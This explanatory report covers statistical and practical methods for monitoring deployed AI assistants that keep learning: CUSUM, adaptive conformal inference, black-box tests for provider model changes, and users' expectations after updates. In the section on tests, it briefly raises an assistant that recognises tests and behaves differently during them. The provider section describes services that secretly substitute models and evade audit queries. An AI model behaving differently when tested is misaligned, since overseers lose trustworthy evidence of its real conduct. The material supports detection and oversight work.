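Few organisations have settled these choices. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, held workshops with more than 200 participants and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report the results, which are mostly a list of gaps. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, how large a deviation should trigger a review, and whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

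### Inputs, outputs and internal state

The inputs are the easiest thing to monitor, because a program can count them without anybody judging the assistant's work. The office could track the share of requests that involve time zones or come from outside the firm. If these shares change, the original tests no longer represent the work, though the assistant may still handle the new work well. This check would also miss a wrong note about invoices if the mix of requests stayed the same.

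The prediction is about mistakes, so someone has to find them to check whether it still holds. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, correct answers for real cases are often late, expensive or never available. For example, the office may not discover a misfiled invoice until the end of the quarter. Complaints give a skewed record because unhappy people are the most likely to respond to a pop-up survey. Checking a random sample of tasks gives a better one. The office can also track signals that need no judgement, such as how often staff rewrite the assistant's drafts, though these can change for harmless reasons.

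Checking the assistant's internal state can give the earliest warning, since a bad note exists before it causes a mistake. The office can log every new note, permission and model version, and a monitor that reads notes as the assistant retrieves them can catch some harmful ones. Developers can also look inside the model with probes, small classifiers that read its internal activity. Chan points out that probes perform about as well as language models used as classifiers, while using a fraction of the compute.

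The office shouldn't rely on the assistant to report that something has changed. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' board-game agent missed more than half of the hidden changes in several settings.

### How often to look, and against what

Checking more often gives faster warning but makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the office compares each week's mistakes with the original record, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 20 weeks in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A sequential test avoids this problem because its threshold allows for repeated checks, so the office can update it after every task.

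The office could use either the record from release or the previous week's results as the baseline. Comparing each week with the one before misses slow drift, as does comparing each model update with its predecessor. The release record is the better baseline for a prediction based on it, but the previous week's results are still useful for dating a sudden change.

### The cumulative-sum test

The best-known sequential test is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose the office wants to know quickly if the mistake rate rises from 1% to 3%. It keeps a running score S, starting at zero, and updates it after every checked task:

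after a mistake: S increases by ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10

after a correct task: S decreases by ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.0204, but never below zero

A mistake is three times as likely at a 3% error rate as at 1%, so it raises the score by the logarithm of 3. A correct task is slightly less likely at 3%, so it lowers the score a little. One mistake followed by 54 correct tasks brings the score back to zero. Because the score can't go below zero, a long good record can't cancel out a later run of mistakes.

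While the mistake rate is 1%, the score tends to fall. At 3% it rises on average by

0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0132 per task

The office raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Statisticians have proved that setting h to ln(A) gives an average of at least A tasks between false alarms. For at least 10,000 tasks, h is ln(10,000), or 9.21. After the rate rises to 3%, the score needs about

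9.21 / 0.0132 ≈ 700 checked tasks

to get there, and about 21 mistakes occur in that time. If the assistant handles 100 tasks a day and staff check them all, the alarm comes after a week.

This threshold is very cautious. The theorem guarantees an average of at least 10,000 tasks between false alarms, but the actual average here is about 1.6 million. By full calculation, a threshold of about 4.2 gives an average close to 10,000 and cuts the delay to about 280 tasks, with 8 mistakes.

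The lower threshold depends more on the assumption that mistakes are independent, because four mistakes in quick succession will reach it, while the higher one takes nine. If one wrong note sends five invoices astray, the lower threshold will trigger an alarm. The office would probably want to know about that note, but the alarm wouldn't mean the overall rate had risen to 3%.

### Small changes, partial checking and an uncertain baseline

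Smaller changes take much longer to detect:

| Invented case: mistake rate rises from 1% to | Delay with guaranteed threshold, checked tasks | Mistakes meanwhile | Delay with calculated threshold, checked tasks | Mistakes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 8,400 | 126 | 1,500 | 23 |
| 2% | 2,350 | 47 | 670 | 13 |
| 3% | 700 | 21 | 280 | 8 |
| 5% | 220 | 11 | 110 | 6 |

Each row uses scores designed for that row's new rate, which the office won't know in advance. With the lower threshold, guessing the wrong rate can delay detection only slightly. The test designed for 3% detects a rise to 2% after about 720 tasks, slightly later than the test designed for 2%.

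Partial checking delays detection even more. If staff check one task in ten, the system completes 7,000 tasks, with 210 mistakes, by the time they have checked 700. False alarms also become ten times rarer per task of work, so the office can lower the threshold to detect the change sooner. If it accepts one false alarm per 1,000 checked tasks, which is still one per 10,000 tasks of work, the delay falls to about 1,260 tasks, with 38 mistakes. This delay is still more than four times as long as when staff check everything.

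The test also assumes that the old rate was exactly 1%, although the original 2,000 tests are compatible with anything from about 0.6% to 1.5%. If the true rate had been 1.5% all along, the lower threshold would produce a false alarm about every 1,800 tasks. An alarm can therefore mean that the original estimate was wrong, and a larger baseline test makes that less likely.

Monitoring inputs as well as mistakes can reveal a change sooner. When the Singapore branch raises the share of time-zone tasks from 10% to 40%, the mistake rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. By the same calculation, a CUSUM on the share of time-zone tasks reaches the guaranteed threshold after about 30 tasks, while a CUSUM on mistakes would take about 1,150.

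### Adaptive conformal inference

Some predictions give a range instead of a rate. Suppose the office predicts each morning how many minutes staff will spend correcting the assistant that day, and wants the range to be wrong on 10% of days. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within 15 minutes of the truth, the range is the new forecast plus or minus 15 minutes. This works when the order of the days doesn't matter, so that the new day is as likely as any other to be unusual. If the assistant is getting worse, errors tend to be larger on later days.

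Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, solve this by adjusting the range after each result:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g(a − errₜ)

Here a is the target miss rate, aₜ is the setting that determines the current width, and g is the step size. The term errₜ is 1 if the result fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers aₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises aₜ by 0.0005, which narrows the next range slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the setting stays level only if one range in ten misses.

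The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. If aₜ falls below zero, the method gives an infinitely wide range, which can't miss, so aₜ rises again. If aₜ goes above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so aₜ falls. It can never move more than g outside the interval from 0 to 1, which means that hits and misses must nearly balance in the target proportion. After T results,

|share of misses − a| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (gT)

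This holds however the assistant or its work changes. In the example, the right-hand side is 181/T, so guaranteeing a result within one percentage point of the target would take 18,100 daily forecasts, or more than 70 years of working days. If the office predicted a range for each of 100 tasks a day, the guarantee would take 181 days. A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

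The method can do much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès tested it on predictions of stock-market volatility, and its miss rate over two-year windows stayed within the variation that chance alone would produce. A version with a fixed setting failed badly on some stocks, such as Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks but featured four on which the fixed version had clearly failed, so those four exaggerate the typical benefit.

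*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The ranges could miss on every quarter-end day and on hardly any others, and still meet the 10% target. They can also miss many times in a row, since starting from 10%, the range becomes infinitely wide only after 23 consecutive misses. So the guarantee offers no protection on any given day, including one when the assistant makes a disastrous mistake.

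Wider ranges can also keep a forecast technically correct after it has stopped being useful, so the office should monitor aₜ. If aₜ stays close to zero, the ranges are meeting their target only because they have become very wide, and the forecast behind them needs replacing.

### Telling harmless changes from harmful ones

Alarms that respond to any change will often go off when nothing is wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm for those it can't adapt to.

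In their method, a program ranks each new case by how strange it looks beside earlier ones, and bets imaginary money that some ranks will come up more often than others. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the bets can't make money in the long run, and the chance of the money ever growing a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100. That much growth is therefore good evidence of a change.

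WATCH runs two of these bets side by side. The main bet tracks how well a model's predictions match the outcomes, and the input bet tracks only the inputs. Prinster and colleagues illustrate them with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If younger patients start arriving, the input bet detects the change, and the main bet gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new patients. The main bet raises no alarm because the program already predicts well for young adults. If the patients are much older than any in the original data, both bets detect a change. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, only the main bet detects a change, which suggests that the patients are the same but the link between their records and their illness has changed.

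With strict control of false alarms, WATCH detected harmful changes three to five times as fast as an earlier method that tracks errors directly. On medical spending data, for example, the average delay was 116 cases instead of 537. The advantage mostly disappeared under a looser standard that allowed a false alarm every 20,000 cases on average. WATCH was then clearly faster on one of three datasets, slightly faster on another and about equal on the third. How many false alarms an office can tolerate may therefore matter more than which of these methods it uses.

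The experiments used small prediction models on tables and images, where the correct outcome arrived after each prediction, but an office assistant's mistakes are harder to score. In later versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues corrected a theorem that had left out an assumption about how new data may depend on the order of past data. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

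### When a provider changes the model

The office may also need to detect changes that its provider hasn't announced. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the model's answers. The tester sends the same prompts to two versions of a service, or to one service at two different times, and collects several answers to each prompt. A simple measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test then calculates

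distance = similarity within sample 1 + similarity within sample 2 − 2 × similarity between the samples

using averages for all three. If both samples come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the samples as within them, and the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates it.

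With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a difference about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). The differences came from compressing the model's weights or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Answers from 11 of the services differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

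Testing many services every hour gets expensive at a dollar per check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. On small open models, this method could detect even a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

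They monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months. Services at one provider, Fireworks, showed 2.2 likely changes each per year, and those at another, Chutes, showed 0.8. At these rates, an office that uses such a service for a year could expect it to change about once or twice. The method works only on services that report probabilities, which were only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

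In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest randomness setting, the model normally gives the same token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only text, and they tried it on 131 services. To show why outside checks are useful, they cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

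*You've Changed* (2025) uses a standard statistical test to compare text samples from different dates, and suggests that developers share samples through community observatories. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses dishonest providers that serve a substitute model but could recognise unusual test queries and send them to the genuine one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines similar evasions, including mixing answers from the two models.

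Another problem is that honest providers also choose settings that affect a model's answers, such as how random they are, so a test has to tolerate these differences. In *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, researchers adjusted model equality testing and the rank-based test to avoid false alarms about honest providers. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test detected a provider that secretly answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model.

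*API-TAIL* instead corrects for differences that affect all the answers, then counts the individual answers that still look unlike the advertised model's. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, and the test never detected it. The test requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so the office couldn't use it on a closed model.

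A test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing to examine unofficial resellers, warns against treating such a result as proof that a reseller serves the model it claims to, since the test covers only the samples collected. Finding a difference doesn't show that the assistant will make more mistakes. The office should run these tests on the model without the assistant's notes, or it will mostly detect what the assistant has learned.

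### Did GPT-4 get worse?

A 2023 dispute shows how a test can detect a real change and still mislead people about what changed. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* On a test that asked whether a given number was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that the model had become much less capable.

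Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that all the numbers in the test were prime. When they tried non-prime numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version was working out the answer, so each would have scored about 50% on a test with half primes and half non-primes. The model's default guess had changed, which looked like a loss of ability because the test contained only primes.

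They made a similar point about a programming test. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The test ran each answer exactly as written, so the marks caused even correct code to fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that these results didn't show a loss of ability. But anyone who had used the March version's answers to predict the June version's would have been badly wrong, and a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had a real problem. The tests had detected a change in propensities, which people mistook for a change in capabilities.

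The office can avoid the same confusion by including cases with opposite correct answers. If it tests only invoices that need a second signature, an assistant that starts asking for one every time will look perfect. Staff should also read a sample of the failures before deciding what an alarm means. A scoring program might count a new date format in file names as 50 mistakes, even if the format causes no trouble for anyone reading the names.

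### Tests that become training

A learning system also learns from its tests, so repeating the same probes can make them useless. Chan warned in a 2025 conference talk that the system may adapt to those probes in particular, especially when feedback is implicit.

Suppose the office runs the same 500 difficult probes through the live assistant every month. Staff correct its mistakes as they would with ordinary work, and the assistant saves the corrections. After a few months it makes 2 mistakes on the old probes, but 14 on 500 new ones of the same kind. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the office used only the old probes, it would conclude that the assistant had improved far more than it had.

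Testing with learning switched off prevents this, but a customer can't always switch it off in a commercial product, and the provider may use the conversations for later training. The office should therefore keep some probes unused until it needs them, then compare their results with those from the old probes.

Neither precaution helps if the assistant can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Rao and colleagues list this possibility among the reasons to measure systems in real use as well as in tests. The office can compare the mistake rate on its probes with the rate on a random sample of real tasks that staff have checked. If the assistant gets 1% of the probes wrong but 3% of the real tasks, and the mix of tasks is the same, the probes aren't a good guide to its ordinary work, whether because it recognises them or because they are too easy.

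Metamorphic testing avoids some of these problems. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then checks whether the answer stays the same. In Chan's example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law the same way by day and by night. The tester doesn't need to know the current law, so the test remains valid after the law changes.

The office could take real requests about invoices and make a copy of each, changing only the supplier's name. The assistant should ask for a second signature on both versions or on neither, even if the rule has changed since the last test. New requests arrive every week, so there is no fixed set of answers to learn, and the tests look like ordinary work.

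Because a language model's answers vary by chance, the office also needs to run unchanged requests twice. Suppose the assistant's two decisions differ on 10 of 500 pairs of identical requests and on 30 of 500 pairs in which only the supplier's name differs. The gap of 20 is about three standard errors, which suggests that the name is affecting decisions when it shouldn't.

But if a wrong note makes the assistant send every invoice to the same wrong folder, it will do so for both versions of each request, and the test won't detect the error. Chan notes that nobody had yet applied metamorphic tests to continual learning, and that they probably wouldn't be enough on their own. People who know where the invoices belong would still need to check some of the assistant's work.

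## Keeping users' expectations in step with a changed system

Staff in the example office rarely look at a test report or a monitor. Each time they decide whether to read a draft before it goes out, they predict what the assistant will do from what it has done for them before. If the assistant changes and their expectations don't, they will check the wrong things. (All numbers for the office are again invented.)

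### How people form expectations

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured 240 people's expectations of an AI. Each person did ten rounds of three kinds of task: checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. In every round they could accept the AI's answer or work alone, and they reported how accurate they thought the AI was. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, so they controlled its accuracy.

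People carried their opinions of the AI from one kind of task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task came with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count this as a bias because the tasks were unrelated. Some carry-over can be sensible when one system does both tasks, but here it depended on people's impressions, and the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. If an update improves the office assistant's emails, staff may therefore trust it more with invoices too.

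Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, prescribes. Everyone could have moved half as far as they should, or many people could have not moved at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses the same data to separate inertia from learning.

Slow revision of expectations matters most after a system changes. Suppose staff trust an assistant with invoices because it has filed 100 in front of them with one mistake, and an update then raises its mistake rate on invoices to 20%. Someone who doesn't know about the update, but sees every result and follows Bayes' rule, will expect a 10% mistake rate after about 90 more invoices. Someone who revises their estimate half as much after each result will need about 260. If staff know about the update and count their earlier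 experience as only 10 invoices, even the slower person will need only about 27.

The AI in Biswas and colleagues' study never changed, so these figures extend their result to a case they didn't test. The figures also depend on people seeing every outcome, but staff who have stopped checking invoices get little evidence that they should start again.

### A better version with new mistakes

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how an update affects habits like these. Their workshop paper from the same year, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describes the game they used. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the job unaided, but players could learn where Marvin made mistakes, for example on blue squares. Accepting Marvin's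 advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. A player could instead get a perfect answer and earn nothing.

Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its advice would break even. A player who knew exactly where it failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object (0.8 × 4).

Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the accuracy of Marvin, an AI system, to 85%. For one group of players, Marvin kept failing on the same kind of object. For a second group, it failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. For a third, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right. This third group did worse than players whose Marvin was never updated, even though theirs had become more accurate. The updates that introduced no new kinds of error improved players' results.

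With these payoffs, a better adviser can lower a player's earnings. Suppose Marvin is still wrong on 15% of objects, all of them where a player used to trust it. If she keeps her old habits, she accepts advice on 80% of objects, and Marvin is right on 65% and wrong on 15%. She earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents per object. If the update had only removed errors, the same habits would still earn 3.2 cents per object, and perfect relearning would add just 0.2 cents. The loss is large partly because a mistake costs four times what a correct answer earns. In the game, players' results settled again as they learned the new pattern.

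Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was, whatever any user expects. Since few updates meet that standard, they also define a score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

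Ten cases from the office show how it works:

| Invented case | Old version | New version | Do staff check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7: routine emails and meetings | Right | Right | No |
| 8: invoice from a new supplier | Right | Wrong | No |
| 9: meeting with Singapore | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 10: second meeting with Singapore | Wrong | Right | Yes |

Of the ten cases, the old version gets eight right and the new version gets nine. The new version gets seven of the old version's eight right, so C is 7/8, or 0.875. Staff caught both of the old version's mistakes, but they miss the new version's only mistake because it is on an invoice, and they don't check invoices. If they did, the update would be locally compatible for them, though C would still be 0.875.

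For a system that rarely fails, C stays near 100% even when all of the new version's mistakes are new. Suppose the old assistant makes 20 mistakes in 2,000 tasks, and the new one makes 10, all on different tasks. The staff have seen none of these 10 mistakes before, but C is 1,970/1,980, or 99.5%. (By Bansal and colleagues' formula, C is 0 only if the new version fails every task the old one got right, although they write that it is 0 when all errors are new.) The share of the new version's mistakes that are new, here 100%, is more useful to the office. As with metamorphic tests, the office should first run the old version twice to see how many "new" mistakes arise by chance.

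Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions ranked cases better, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

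A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. The first gains cost little accuracy, while later ones cost more.

### Guessing from one task to another

Marvin's players saw the same kinds of object again and again, but people who use a general-purpose assistant often have to guess how it will do on a task they have never given it.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. Their revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict fairly well. BERT estimated that people revised their estimates 46% of the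 time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one. People tended to lower their expectations for hard questions after the model failed an easy one, but a success on an easy question changed their expectations little.

These guesses often fail because a model's abilities don't cluster the way a person's do. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also tracked the players' positions in one question about a football match but not in another with almost identical wording.

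In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve advanced problems may trust it with all mathematics, and if they ask about all three kinds equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model's user asks only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

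Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with people's estimated expectations. GPT-4 matched those expectations best if people would use a model whenever they thought it had at least a 50% chance of being right. If people required a 99% chance, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the small model Alpaca.

That ranking is weaker evidence than the example. The gap is small, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from BERT. At the 99% threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. When a model gives more right answers, people's expectations of it rise generally, including for questions it will get wrong. GPT-4 got fewer questions wrong than the small models, but that barely improves its score.

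The models are now old, but people have had trouble predicting AI in newer studies too. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. The paper also cites Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect a language model to struggle with whatever people find hard.

### Assistants that remember

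An assistant's memory can change its behaviour in ways that many users misunderstand. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of participants thought that a chatbot's memory ends with the conversation. A user who believes this might start a new chat to get rid of a flawed instruction. If the assistant has saved the instruction, the new chat will have the same fault, but the user will think it is gone.

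Users may also expect a note to affect only the topic it covers. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a saved claim raised the failure rate by about 20 percentage points even when the follow-up questions were about a different domain. Someone who told the assistant how to file old contracts may not think to check whether its travel advice has changed.

Users put work into learning how an assistant behaves, and an update can make what they learned out of date. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built prompts and work processes around them. One called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5 had forgotten the rapport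 they had with GPT-4o and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with it.

OpenAI had promoted GPT-5's lower rate of hallucination, or made-up content. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, quotes a user who found GPT-4o sharp at criticising fiction but caught GPT-5 hallucinating twice in one session. GPT-5 could hallucinate less on average and still make new errors in one person's work. Like other complaints, these posts are better evidence of the problems an update can cause than of how many people experience them.

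### When every copy is different

An office that is thinking of buying an AI assistant that doesn't keep learning can find out a lot from other users' reviews. If every copy is the same, 50 reviews covering 400 tasks each are as useful as one record of 20,000 tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect copies to learn separately, and each review would then describe a different system.

Let m be the number of reviewed copies, n the tasks per copy, p the average mistake rate and τ the typical difference between one copy's rate and the average. The standard error when predicting the office's own copy is then

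√(τ²(1 + 1/m) + p(1−p)/(mn))

Suppose an office estimates the mistake rate of its own copy of a system by averaging 50 reviews of other copies, each covering 400 tasks. If the average rate is 1% and all copies are identical, the estimate's standard error is 0.07 percentage points. If the copies' rates typically differ from the average by 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.51 points, and more reviews will barely reduce it. The office would get about the same precision by checking 400 of its own copy's tasks.

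A warning about one copy of an assistant may also not apply to others. If one office reports that its assistant sends invoices to the wrong folder, the cause may be a note that no other copy has. Similarly, a phrase that makes one copy ask before booking may have no effect on another. Faults in the shared weights still affect every copy, so someone who finds a fault should repeat the task with memory switched off. Other users need the warning if the fault persists. If it disappears, the warning should include the note that caused it.

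A provider can also pool what the system learns from all its users and update a single model. Reviews and warnings then apply to everyone again, but only until the next update.

### Learning what one user wants

Learning can also make an assistant easier to predict. Suppose a new assistant asks its manager about half the time before it moves a meeting. If she guesses whether it will ask, she is wrong about half the time, however long she uses it. If it learns that she wants to be asked, and then asks in 98% of cases, she can predict that it will ask and be wrong only once in 50.

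People may also find it natural to predict an assistant's behaviour by thinking of what they would do themselves. This works poorly for an unfamiliar model, but better for an assistant that has learned its user's preferences. It mainly helps that user, though, and a colleague who covers for the manager may find the manager's assistant harder to predict than a new one. How well it works also depends on what the assistant has had a chance to learn. Even if the manager knows that her assistant asks before moving meetings, she can't infer from that whether it will ask before paying an invoice.

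The evidence for this benefit is indirect. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends Bansal and colleagues' penalty by fitting it to each user's history. One version improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 10% on average, but the gain was 3% for one user and 53% for another. Three of the eight versions made the trade-off worse on average. The "users" were household categories in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, and the test did not ask anyone to predict the system's behaviour.

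In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the program picked a ready-made agent that matched the corrections as closely as possible. In the group that received every update automatically, the agent improved in 74% of comparisons on the board where people had corrected it, but in only 65% across a wider set of boards. These figures measure performance, and an agent can perform better without becoming more predictable.

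Researchers could directly test whether users' expectations keep up with a changing assistant by asking them each week to predict what their assistant will do on a few tasks, with learning switched on in half of the assistants and off in the rest.

### Notices, memory, versions and practice

Providers should at least tell users that a system has changed, but an announcement alone doesn't show them what to check. Solomon and colleagues compared ways of showing an update. They warned participants that the update might make the agent worse, then let most of them watch the old and new agents side by side and choose one. When the new agent was worse overall, participants chose correctly 42.0% of the time if they saw both agents on the board they had just corrected, and 72.7% of the time if they saw both on a board where the agents' scores differed most. Participants were about equally satisfied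 with the two kinds of demonstration, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the difference.

A useful notice to the office would therefore show tasks that the old and new versions handle differently, starting with the new mistakes. It should also give the overall mistake rate, because examples chosen to show differences make a change look bigger than it is. Announcing every new note would make the important ones easy to miss, so the office could announce only notes that change how the assistant handles a familiar kind of task.

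Users also need to see the agent's memory. Mao and colleagues found that editing a saved note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. Their agents could save a claim in a user profile, a memory file or a reusable skill, so a settings page that shows only one of these may leave out the note the user needs to edit.

Version pinning means staying on a dated snapshot of a model after a newer version comes out. It gives staff time to prepare, but the snapshot may not be the version they know. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the latest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024, and OpenAI has not provided one for the later version. Pinning fixes only the model, so an office that wants to keep the assistant its staff know must also save a copy of the notes.

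Practice lets staff learn the new pattern of mistakes before those mistakes affect real work. Staff could take a mix of 20 tasks, some ordinary and some on which the two versions differ, predict whether the new version will get each one right, and see the correct result immediately. Marvin's players got feedback like this in every round, but office staff rarely get it in their everyday work. Without the ordinary tasks, a run of failures could make staff distrust the assistant on every task, just as impressions carried over between tasks in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

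How much practice people need probably depends on how easy the pattern of errors is to learn. Bansal and colleagues found that simple, consistent patterns were easier for players to learn. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), which tested 577 people with errors on either easy or hard tasks, proposes varying how easy the pattern is to learn in later experiments. Until there is a better rule, the office can use the staff's own predictions to judge whether they have practised enough. Anyone whose guesses about invoices are no better at the end of the practice than at the start should keep checking every invoice.

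## Deciding when to test again and what to keep fixed

The office can't test its assistant after every note it saves, so it has to decide in advance what will make it test again. A re-test trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to do so. The office should fix its triggers early because, once results start to look bad, people can usually find a reason to wait. (All numbers for the office are again invented.)

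Larger organisations can't test after every change either. Chan asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which would create 720,000 new versions a day.

### Five possible triggers

Elapsed time is the simplest trigger for a new test. A scheduled date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But it doesn't account for how much the assistant has done, so the office would test too late in a busy quarter and too early in a quiet one. Testing after a set number of tasks solves this, but the office should still set a maximum number of months between tests, because rules and colleagues change even while the assistant is idle.

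A count of what the assistant has learned, such as new notes or training examples, is closer to the cause of drift, but some lessons matter far more than others. A single highly rated refund seems to have been enough to change the behaviour of the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested.

The office could also measure how far the assistant has moved from its tested state. Barez, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that regulators set a limit on this distance and that crossing it automatically trigger a new evaluation. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to measure the distance for general-purpose models. Testers can compare capability profiles or individual answers before and after a modification, or use figures about the modification itself as an indirect measure.

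Distance from the tested state tracks behaviour directly, but it covers only the behaviour that testers measure, and it treats improvement and deterioration alike. For example, an assistant that cuts its mistakes on time-zone tasks from 5.5% to 1.75% has moved a long way from its tested state, even though it has improved. Nobody knows where to set the limit either, and Barez says that no mature theory of drift bounds or re-evaluation triggers exists yet.

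A new kind of use can prompt a test before any mistake happens. The office knows when it gives the assistant permission to approve invoices, so it can first test how the assistant handles them. It is less likely to notice a gradual change, such as staff asking the assistant to book more and more trips because they find it does this well.

Finally, an incident can make immediate testing necessary, for example if the assistant sends payroll data outside the firm. But by then the harm has happened, and a single event is poor evidence of how often such events occur. One leak in 3,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 540. An office that relied on incidents alone might also go for years without testing if none happened to occur.

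### A schedule for the office

Suppose the office can tolerate an error of up to m in the mistake rate it relies on. The error has two parts, the margin of the last test and the drift since then. If each test uses n tasks and the next test comes after T tasks of ordinary work, then

m = 2s/√n + dT

where s is √(p(1−p)) and d is the drift per task, as in the earlier calculation of the best window. A larger test has a smaller margin, which leaves more room for drift, so the office can wait longer before the next one. The cheapest plan uses the fewest test tasks per task of work, n/T. Solving the equation for T and setting the slope of n/T to zero gives

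n = 9s²/m² and T = m/(3d)

Under this plan, the test's margin uses up two-thirds of the tolerated error and drift uses up the rest.

With a mistake rate of 1%, drift of 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 tasks and a tolerance of 1 point, the office needs a test of about 900 tasks after every 3,300 tasks of work. At 100 tasks a day, that is every six or seven weeks. The first retest can come after about 5,600 tasks, or eleven weeks, because the original test used 2,000 tasks and had a smaller margin of error.

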